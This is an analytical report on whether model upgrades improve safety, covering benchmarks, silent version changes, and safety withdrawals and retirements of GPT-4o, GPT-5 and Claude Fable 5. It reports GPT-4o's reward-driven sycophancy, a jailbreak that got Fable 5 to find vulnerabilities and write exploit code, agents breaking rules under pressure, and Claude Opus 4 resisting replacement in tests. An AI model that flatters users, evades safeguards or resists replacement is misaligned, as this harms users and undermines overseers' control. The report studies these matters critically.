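The benchmark, updated since 2025, now compares 12 recent models with nine predecessors. The rate of violations fell in five model families and rose in four. Each recent model completed between 74 and 80 runs, so at violation rates around 30%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two versions could be due to chance. The result doesn't support the idea that newer agents are reliably safer, but it is also only weak evidence that any particular family got worse.

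Differences between developers were much larger than differences between versions from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while the violation rate was 21% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for Grok 4.20. For an agent that works towards targets, the choice of developer may matter more than having that developer's latest version.

### Security of the code that models write

Insecure code is another fault that can reach people who never chose the model. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families across three successive releases. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. The researchers tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood attacks using harmful input. Like most programmers' requests, the prompts did not mention security.

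The researchers focused on programs that work but fail the attack test, because a programmer is likely to accept them. The next table shows how many percentage points the share of such programs has changed since the first release in each family's main models.

| Developer | Releases compared | Change at second release | Change at third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
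| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1 (not significant) | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0 (not significant) | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, Qwen 3 Coder, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 (not significant) | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, 4.7, 5.2 | −1.4 (not significant) | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code | +0.5 (not significant) | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 (not significant) |

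In every model family, the third release wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the first did. Even so, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but were insecure. For Google's models, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about the same amount, so the share that worked but were insecure hardly changed.

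The order of releases matters to a customer who upgrades one step at a time. All of OpenAI's improvement came with GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5. Santos de Moura and colleagues also calculated how often a model produces at least one secure program in 50 attempts. By that measure, the middle releases from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot were significantly worse than the first ones.

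Upgrades also brought back particular weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 categories of weakness the researchers examined closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro often ran text from users as if it were code, a mistake that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped making. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek let an attacker slow a program down with a specially written search pattern, because they use a more flexible search method than earlier models did.

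Some weaknesses barely changed in any family. Nearly all the models wrote user input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had earlier tested 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families on the same tasks. The share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 36% to 14% over four GPT versions, close to the fall from 30% to 13% in the later study. It also fell for Claude Sonnet but not for Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues found improvement in all five open-weight families they tested, so Llama's result does not represent open-weight models in general.

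The tasks are older than most of the models, and some may have been in the training data, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Training on the tasks would not explain the weaknesses that stayed or came back. The researchers ran the 20 open-weight models on their own hardware, so the changes in those results must come from the models themselves and not from a developer's filter.

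### Whether a pinned version stays fixed

All these comparisons treat a dated snapshot as fixed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that OpenAI silently updated one, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, between May and June 2026.

Liu had a model answer questions in one of 11 styles, such as working step by step or using analogies, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with a standard one. The program then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how strongly the preferences learned on one kind of task affected the styles chosen on another, where 0 means no effect and anything above 0.5 is strong. In May, eight runs averaged 1.18 in one direction between the tasks and 1.09 in the other. In June, eight runs of the same experiment all gave exactly 0.

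A fault or substitution at the reseller api2d is a simpler explanation than a silent update, which Liu called the only plausible one. The requests went through api2d on their way to OpenAI, and Liu could not see what api2d did with them. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot name through a different reseller, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned, at 1.25 and 0.95. If OpenAI had changed the weights, it would have had to change them back within weeks or serve different weights to the two resellers.

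The exact zeros are also evidence of a fault. The experiment starts with equal weight on every style, so the result would be 0 in every run if the program never received a usable verdict. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu discarded a GPT-4o result in which two other measures were exactly 0, calling it a data artefact.

Liu describes the DMXAPI run as a completed replication on the official API, but also writes that nobody attempted such a replication. The paper cites no statement by OpenAI about the snapshot. Liu did not test safety, and even if the change were real, it would be in which answers GPT-4o prefers.

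Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report a smaller case in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign that the model had changed without notice. However, they used Anthropic's web interface, which does not offer fixed versions, and ran each prompt only three to five times. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so randomness could explain the failure.

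The same paper cites a fall in the share of GPT-4's code that was directly executable, from 52% to 10% over three months in 2023, as a change without a new version. However, the figure comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which compared two versions of GPT-4, so it doesn't show that either version changed.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name and weights stay the same. Chishti and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another put stray characters into the output. Customers had not changed the model name, and Anthropic's promise of fixed weights does not cover these parts of the service.

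Compression is another possible cause. Companies that run models often store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues repeated their secret-key test on compressed versions of open-weight models. One distribution of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 18% of attempts uncompressed and in 70% at two bits per weight. With compression, the rate rose from 21% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 6% to 2% for one distribution of Llama 2. A host could therefore change a model's safety without any new training. None of these studies shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so under a dated name.

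Customers could check for such changes more directly than Liu did. A model calculates a probability for each word it might write next, and some APIs return these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that comparing them over time can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. But only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned the probabilities, and outsiders rarely monitor APIs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a cheaper statistical test for customers with no special access. A pinned version probably stays fixed, but without routine monitoring, customers mostly rely on the developer's assurance that it does.

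### Which safety properties improve

Over two or three generations, models have become better at resisting published attacks and writing secure code, which supports the developers' claim that newer models are safer. The claim is much less reliable for a single upgrade. Some recent models are worse than their predecessors at resisting new or persuasive attacks, resisting harmful requests with images, or following rules under pressure. Customers who skip several releases are therefore more likely to gain safety than those who upgrade by one release, but they wait longer for it.

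None of the independent comparisons measured sycophancy or how well a model replies to someone in distress, though problems in these areas are two of the main reasons for wanting a weight-level fix. OpenAI's good result for the retrained GPT-5 Instant came from its own test, on a model in ChatGPT. Developers publish other safety tests, but customers often can't match the results to the version they call. An API customer who migrates to avoid these faults therefore has to rely on the developer's claims.

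## Cases where developers changed or withdrew a model for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about three safety problems in models already in use to work out who received the remedy, when, and how it affected API customers. The retirement of GPT-4o is a fourth case. OpenAI gave practical reasons for it, but one of its researchers argued publicly that the model was unsafe.

| Case | Remedy | Users of the developer's app | Callers of a fixed API name |
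|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | New system prompt, then the previous weights | Back on the previous version within about five days | Kept their 2024 weights throughout |
| GPT-5 and distress, October 2025 | Retrained weights | Received them from 3 October 2025 | Old weights available until 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o retirement | Removal | Lost the model on 13 February 2026 | Old weights available until 14 January 2027 |
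| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspension, then a new classifier | Lost access on 12 June, regained it on 1 July | The same, with a longer wait on other companies' clouds |

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each with new training aimed at its personality and helpfulness. It began releasing another on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

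The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with several other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

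The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

The withdrawal was quick:

1. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing the update.
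2. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt in ChatGPT to reduce the worst of the behaviour.
3. On Monday 28 April, it began returning ChatGPT to the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.
4. On Tuesday 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the previous version and that paying users would follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

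OpenAI could act this fast because it had the previous weights and only had to send ChatGPT's traffic back to them. Users didn't have to do anything.

Both of OpenAI's statements, the long explanation and the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describe an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and do not mention the API. OpenAI released the dated GPT-4o snapshots in May, August and November 2024, before it trained the update. API users who had pinned one of these snapshots would have received the sycophantic weights only if OpenAI had swapped the weights behind a dated name, and neither statement suggests that it did.

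Developers who called the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` probably received the sycophantic version in April 2025 and were moved off it a few days later. When OpenAI introduced the alias in August 2024, it promised that the name would point to the latest GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's API changelog lists neither change, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't happen, because the changelog also omits an earlier change that OpenAI confirmed. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted OpenAI's developer account on X as confirming that the alias had received the improved GPT-4o released in ChatGPT in March 2025.

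The system prompt that OpenAI changed on the Sunday night was ChatGPT's, so anyone calling the alias probably had to wait for the old weights to return. Few production applications were likely affected, since the alias cost $5 per million input tokens, twice the price of ordinary GPT-4o.

In the same March message, OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". It seems never to have done so under the GPT-4o name, since the newest dated version on its retirement list is still from November 2024. Customers who pinned GPT-4o therefore missed both the improvements of early 2025 and the faulty update that followed.

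Pinning protected these customers from a bad update, but it also left them with weights that OpenAI had released before it tested for sycophancy. Those earlier versions were not necessarily free of it, since OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test later models for sycophancy before release and to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a release. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations.

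### GPT-5 and people in distress

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it was still working on better tests and safer behaviour for conversations about mental and emotional distress, as the model's original safety document noted, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The retrained version reached ChatGPT 57 days later, on 3 October.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less frequent.

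The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the results for each subject. The last column below is calculated from them.

| Subject | Acceptable answers before | Acceptable answers after | Fall in unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | 94% |

None of the three reductions is between 65% and 80%, so OpenAI's headline figure probably comes from a different measurement. *ChatGPT*, from the German technology site heise, points out that OpenAI also used inconsistent baselines. OpenAI compared the updated model with GPT-4o when it reported 52% fewer bad answers about suicide and self-harm, but with the earlier GPT-5 in a test of 1,000 difficult conversations. The comparison with GPT-4o seems to rest on the experts' review of more than 1,800 answers, in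 which GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers, depending on the subject.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which also defined an acceptable answer. The comparison with GPT-4o is the better evidence because outside experts judged the answers, and it is also the more cautious result. Even so, the gain on psychosis is so large that a somewhat different definition would probably not eliminate it.

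OpenAI describes the update as a change to "ChatGPT's default model" and does not name any API model that received it. Its API changelog for October 2025 lists several new models, such as GPT-5 Pro, but not this update. The API model most likely to have received it is the chat version of GPT-5, which was meant to match ChatGPT and had no pinned version, only a name that pointed to a changing model. The changelog also omitted the GPT-4o change in March, so this update may have reached the API without being listed.

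OpenAI kept better records in 2026. It logged the moves of its GPT-5.2 chat name on 10 February and its GPT-5.3 chat name on 16 March. On 28 May, it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT and the API together. If it had handled the October change this way, customers could have seen which model name to call.

The dated snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` did not receive the update, assuming that OpenAI keeps dated weights fixed. It will remain available until 11 December 2026, 434 days after the retrained model reached ChatGPT. This is the longest delay of the four cases, but its harm is hard to judge from the dates alone.

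The pre-update figures are for GPT-5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT. The dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, is a different model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI had chosen its reasoning models for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT before the update, so customers who called the snapshot may have had fairly good answers all along. That is less certain for those who set it to reason as little as possible for faster replies, which OpenAI allowed from the start.

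GPT-5.1, the next flagship model with a dated snapshot, came out on 13 November, 41 days after the update. OpenAI's changelog describes it as better at following instructions, writing code and working as an agent, and does not mention distress. A company running a study app for teenagers on the August snapshot could have moved to GPT-5.1 to get the new behaviour, but it could not have told from the changelog whether OpenAI had included the October training.

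### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default. Users objected on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users and promised substantial notice before any future removal. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that some users had built their work around GPT-4o's speed and its handling of images and sound. Others valued its tone and emotional responsiveness, and some of these used it as a confidant, a romantic partner or their main source of comfort.

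While GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT, OpenAI also reduced the risk by routing some sensitive conversations to another model. It began testing this router in September 2025 and applied it even to people who had chosen GPT-4o. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). People could therefore keep GPT-4o for ordinary conversations but not always for the ones that mattered most to them. Turley described the router as a ChatGPT feature, so it probably did not cover products that called GPT-4o through the API.

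OpenAI then retired the model in stages. In November 2025 it emailed API customers that it would shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest` in mid-February. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI regarded the model as a legacy system with low API use compared with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was also cheaper, at $1.25 per million input tokens instead of $2.50, with the same output price. A spokesperson stressed that the announcement covered only the API, and OpenAI had not yet set a date for removing the model from ChatGPT.

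OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT in January 2026. It said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could easily have been several hundred thousand people, since OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The share was probably higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

OpenAI again gave a practical reason, low use, when it removed o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026. The safety argument for retiring GPT-4o came from an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as Roon. On 6 November 2025 he called the model "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but kept to the argument. He thought training on human ratings had made the model prone to flattery, mirroring people's emotions and reinforcing delusions. He also took the campaign to save it as evidence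 of the fault, arguing that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

The campaign is weak evidence by itself, because people also become attached to products that help them, and users may want to keep a tool because they find it better than its replacement. Roon's argument needs evidence that GPT-4o's answers did harm, or at least were worse than those of the models replacing it. The expert review that OpenAI published ten days before his post offers some. It found more problematic answers from GPT-4o than from the updated GPT-5 on the subjects where attachment is most dangerous, but it does not show how often GPT-4o reinforced a delusion in ordinary use.

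Users' attachment to a model is also a safety concern, because someone who relies on a chatbot as a main source of comfort may suffer when it is withdrawn on a fixed date, whatever its faults. OpenAI's notice gave people time to prepare, but longer notice would not remove the loss. Routing only risky messages to a safer model is gentler, though some users objected to that too.

Roon spoke for himself, and OpenAI's API schedule does not look like that of a company withdrawing a dangerous model. The alias closed on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, but customers could still call the August and November 2024 snapshots for another eleven months. These snapshots differ from the version ChatGPT users campaigned for, because OpenAI changed the model's personality several times after releasing them, and they may be more or less sycophantic than the 2025 versions. API customers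 could still build companion apps on them after OpenAI had stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work.

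Three days later the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

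Customers lost access within hours. All times below are US Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

1. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received the order.
2. At 8:50 pm, it posted a notice that covered its Claude app and its API. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves a copy.
3. At about 9:26 pm, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all Regions, as a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows.
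4. From 9:59 pm, API requests for Fable 5 failed with a "not found" error that told callers to use Claude Opus 4.8, according to Willison (2026).

For applications, this had the same effect as a retirement without notice, although Anthropic promises 60 days' notice. Companies that had moved their products to Fable 5 in those first three days had an outage unless their software switched to another model automatically. Anthropic's other models kept working, so companies that had stayed on Opus 4.8 were unaffected. This gives customers a reason to wait before they migrate to a new model.

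The government's letter did not explain its concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

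Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. But if the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

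Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It holds that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over a single narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the standard applied to everyone. This objection depends on how narrow the bypass was. By Anthropic's own reasoning, a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities would justify a withdrawal, but the company said no tester had found one. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a transparent and technically grounded process.

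Anthropic responded by training a new classifier over about two weeks while it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

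Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit still reaches nothing harmful. This margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier widened it further and blocks more ordinary coding and debugging work.

The government lifted its order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day to the Claude apps and Anthropic's own API. Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry waited longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

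Anthropic reported no retraining of Fable 5, so customers returned to the same weights under the same name. Its behaviour changed, however, because some requests it would have answered in June now went to another model. A company that had tested it on debugging tasks before the suspension had good reason to test it again, though nobody had to migrate to receive the fix.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way of scoring jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can agree on which ones need an urgent response. The draft asks four questions:

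- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

Anthropic commits to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first question. The draft doesn't specify when a developer should withdraw a model.

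### No retirement under the safety exception

OpenAI attributes none of the retirements on its deprecation list of 18 November 2026 to its safety exception. Its API changelog for late May to early November 2026 lists no safety withdrawals either. GPT-4o's shortened notice in October remains unexplained. The changelog omits that announcement, although it included the retirement of OpenAI's transcription models in August.

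OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5.5 Cyber, a preview model for cybersecurity, looks like an ordinary change of generation rather than an early withdrawal. OpenAI deprecated it on 5 November 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Cyber, and gave 88 days' notice, although its rules allow as little as two weeks for a preview. OpenAI recommends that customers switch to the most capable cyber model available to them, since access depends on its approval.

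Apart from the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI's closest case to a safety withdrawal is an o4-mini snapshot that it began removing from ChatGPT in June 2025 after content flags rose. OpenAI made both changes in its own app, where it could switch users to another version at once. In the API, suddenly retiring a model breaks customers' software, so OpenAI has a strong reason to prefer fixes that leave the old model running.

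OpenAI's API changes in 2026 fit this preference. In June it let customers request moderation scores, which rate a prompt and its answer for harmful content, along with the model's reply. The same month it added a dashboard that shows customers which requests OpenAI has blocked and which end users sent them. Both help customers who check them, but neither changes an old model's answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI monitors agents' work on supported requests and can stop a conversation for review if it detects signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. OpenAI announced this monitoring only for Astra, so customers on older models can't assume they have it.

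## Preserved weights and access after retirement

When a developer retires a model, requests to it fail, but its weights can still exist as files. If the developer only stores them, nobody outside the company sees the old behaviour again. If it keeps running them for a few approved customers or for all its subscribers, the old behaviour stays in use, along with any faults that later training removed. Developers use the word "retired" for all of these cases.

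### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) covers every model the company has released publicly or deployed for significant internal use. Anthropic will keep the weights for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to run them, because the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

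Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retirement that the promise is meant to reduce:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful steps when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers lose the chance to study past models and compare them with present ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of the four.

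The evidence for the first point comes from fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. It argued for its continued existence, especially when the new model had different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic thinks that training models to accept retirement and retiring them more gently could both make such behaviour less likely. It cites no test of whether a promise to keep the weights has that effect.

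In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström thinks the four points add up to a considerable case but calls this part of it misguided. He argues that if a developer has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI system, it should not have deployed that system.

Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company does. In his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to handing the weights to somebody else if it closes. He otherwise praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI developers. Campaigners for GPT-4o have asked OpenAI to at least promise publicly not to delete that model, but OpenAI had not responded, according to ITHome's October 2026 Chinese news report *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. OpenAI and others may keep their old weights anyway, since Anthropic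 describes this as a small, low-cost step.

Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of retired models does not delay any safety fix, because stored weights are not used to answer requests. That could change if Anthropic makes past models publicly available again, as it hopes to do at some point. Those models' faults would then reach users again unless Anthropic added safeguards around the weights.

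### Interviews with retiring models

As part of the same commitments, Anthropic interviews each retiring model about its development and use, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic stores the transcripts and its own analysis of the model's deployment with the weights. It does not commit to acting on the preferences.

The first interview was a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the October 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that the model was generally neutral about its retirement, and that it asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page for those users.

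Mowshowitz quotes several people who doubt the neutral answer, partly because they find recent Claude models more reserved with Anthropic's employees. They want outside interviewers, and Mowshowitz agrees that a wider range of interviews would help. But he doesn't assume that the more emotional answers people get elsewhere are the real ones, since those also depend on the context.

Training makes the answers even harder to interpret. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones significantly less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the developer. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic trained them to accept retirement, as it said it wanted to. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*,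 thought Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. The models' answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The interviews do not expose users to old weights, but they provide little information about safety faults. Anthropic's analysis of a model's deployment could be more useful if it recorded faults found while the model was in service. The commitments do not specify whether the analysis will include these faults or whether Anthropic will publish it.

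### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it running. All paying users of claude.ai, Anthropic's app, can still choose it. Companies and researchers can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic promises in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* to grant access liberally.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character and because it was the company's most aligned model when it came out in March 2024. In its interview, Opus 3 said it would like to keep sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish an essay a week for at least three months, reviewing but not editing each one. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*,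 the company usually keeps a retired model's weights internally and the public loses access.

This arrangement prolongs the use of old weights. Opus 3 lacks whatever safety training Anthropic developed in the two years after its release, and "most aligned" was a comparison with the models that existed in early 2024. People who use Opus 3 in the app have at least picked it, but an application with API access may serve people who don't know which model is answering them, as with any pinned version. Anthropic gives no figures for the use of Opus 3 and no end date for access.

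Still, this probably affects few people. Developers have to apply for access for a new application, so it can't stay on Opus 3 through neglect, as so many of the projects in Kim's study do on their old models. Anthropic also still runs the weights itself, so it can put new classifiers in front of them.

### Access that customers buy

OpenAI defines a model as shut down when it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Some customers may be able to keep using it after that date by paying for dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for them), which they must ask OpenAI's sales team about. OpenAI does not list the models it offers this way, the price or how long access can last. AWS also mentions private arrangements for continued access to models on Bedrock.

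Such contracts weaken the one firm limit on how long old weights stay in use. If OpenAI sold a customer dedicated capacity for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, that customer's users could go without the October retraining on distress for longer than the published retirement dates suggest. OpenAI describes the option in general terms and does not exclude models with known safety weaknesses.

Reserved capacity makes most sense for customers with heavy traffic or an expensive migration. Outsiders cannot count these contracts. There may be few of them, but a single one could involve more people than hundreds of small applications.

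### What it costs to keep serving a model

Most arguments for wider access start by disputing Anthropic's claim about cost, but Mowshowitz accepts that full access to every old model would be impractical. He says engineers would have to keep each model compatible with changing systems, and the developer would have to either leave computers idle between requests or make users wait while a copy starts up. He still thinks developers should keep their major models available, if necessary at a higher price and with worse performance, as a gesture of goodwill and to enable research.

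Commenters on the copy of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* on the forum LessWrong were less convinced that the cost is high. One pointed out that OpenAI offers about a hundred models in its API. Another suggested restarting old models from time to time, and a third replied that this would have most of the cost of running them continuously and few of the benefits. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how much of the expense is computing and how much is maintenance, which would settle the disagreement.

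Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, argue that computing is the smaller part of the cost of keeping an old model available, because a developer can reduce it as demand falls. They founded Anima Labs and oppose retirement in general. They propose that a non-profit foundation take over old models, or that Bedrock customers pay in advance for dedicated capacity, which would leave Anthropic with little upkeep.

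OpenAI has given a different reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* quotes the company as saying that retiring models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use. If limited attention is the main constraint, cheaper computing would not change the decision, but a foundation with its own engineers might.

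### How much old behaviour each proposal would keep in use

People who want more than storage have proposed several arrangements, and these differ greatly in how many users would stay on old weights.

| Proposal | Supporters | Old behaviour still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Access for approved researchers, with monitoring and limits on use | Tessera and Janus, as an alternative to full retirement | Very little |
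| Slower and more expensive public access | Mowshowitz | Some, though price and speed would put off large products |
| Retirement only once demand has fallen | Tessera and Janus | A lot, because the busiest old models would stay longest |
| Publication of the weights | Some GPT-4o campaigners | No end date, and the developer could not add safeguards |

The third proposal is the hardest to reconcile with safety. Tessera and Janus say that Claude Sonnet 3.6 was still profitable and more popular on OpenRouter than many newer models when Anthropic retired it, and they see this as a reason to have kept it. But a fault in a popular model reaches more people, and some of the demand for an old model comes from applications whose owners have forgotten about it. If the shutdown had depended on demand, the applications that Kim found were late to migrate would have helped to postpone it.

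Tessera and Janus also answer the objection that old models are easier to misuse. They argue that attackers with serious aims need the strongest models, and that anyone who wants an unrestricted model can download one. They cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. Older models could not have carried it out. This is a good argument about attackers, but it does not apply to sycophancy or poor answers to people in distress, which harm ordinary users who were not looking for a weaker model.

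The campaign to keep GPT-4o shows that a model's faults can be hard to separate from the qualities users value. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an established relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style of interaction. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Training a model to encourage less dependence may also remove some of what these users valued.

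Among posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to GPT-4o, and only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. Of the same posts, 21% objected to changes in the model's behaviour, mainly from routing, system settings, safety mechanisms and restrictions. Keeping the old weights available with new safeguards around them would reduce the risk more than any other form of continued access, but it would not be enough for these users.

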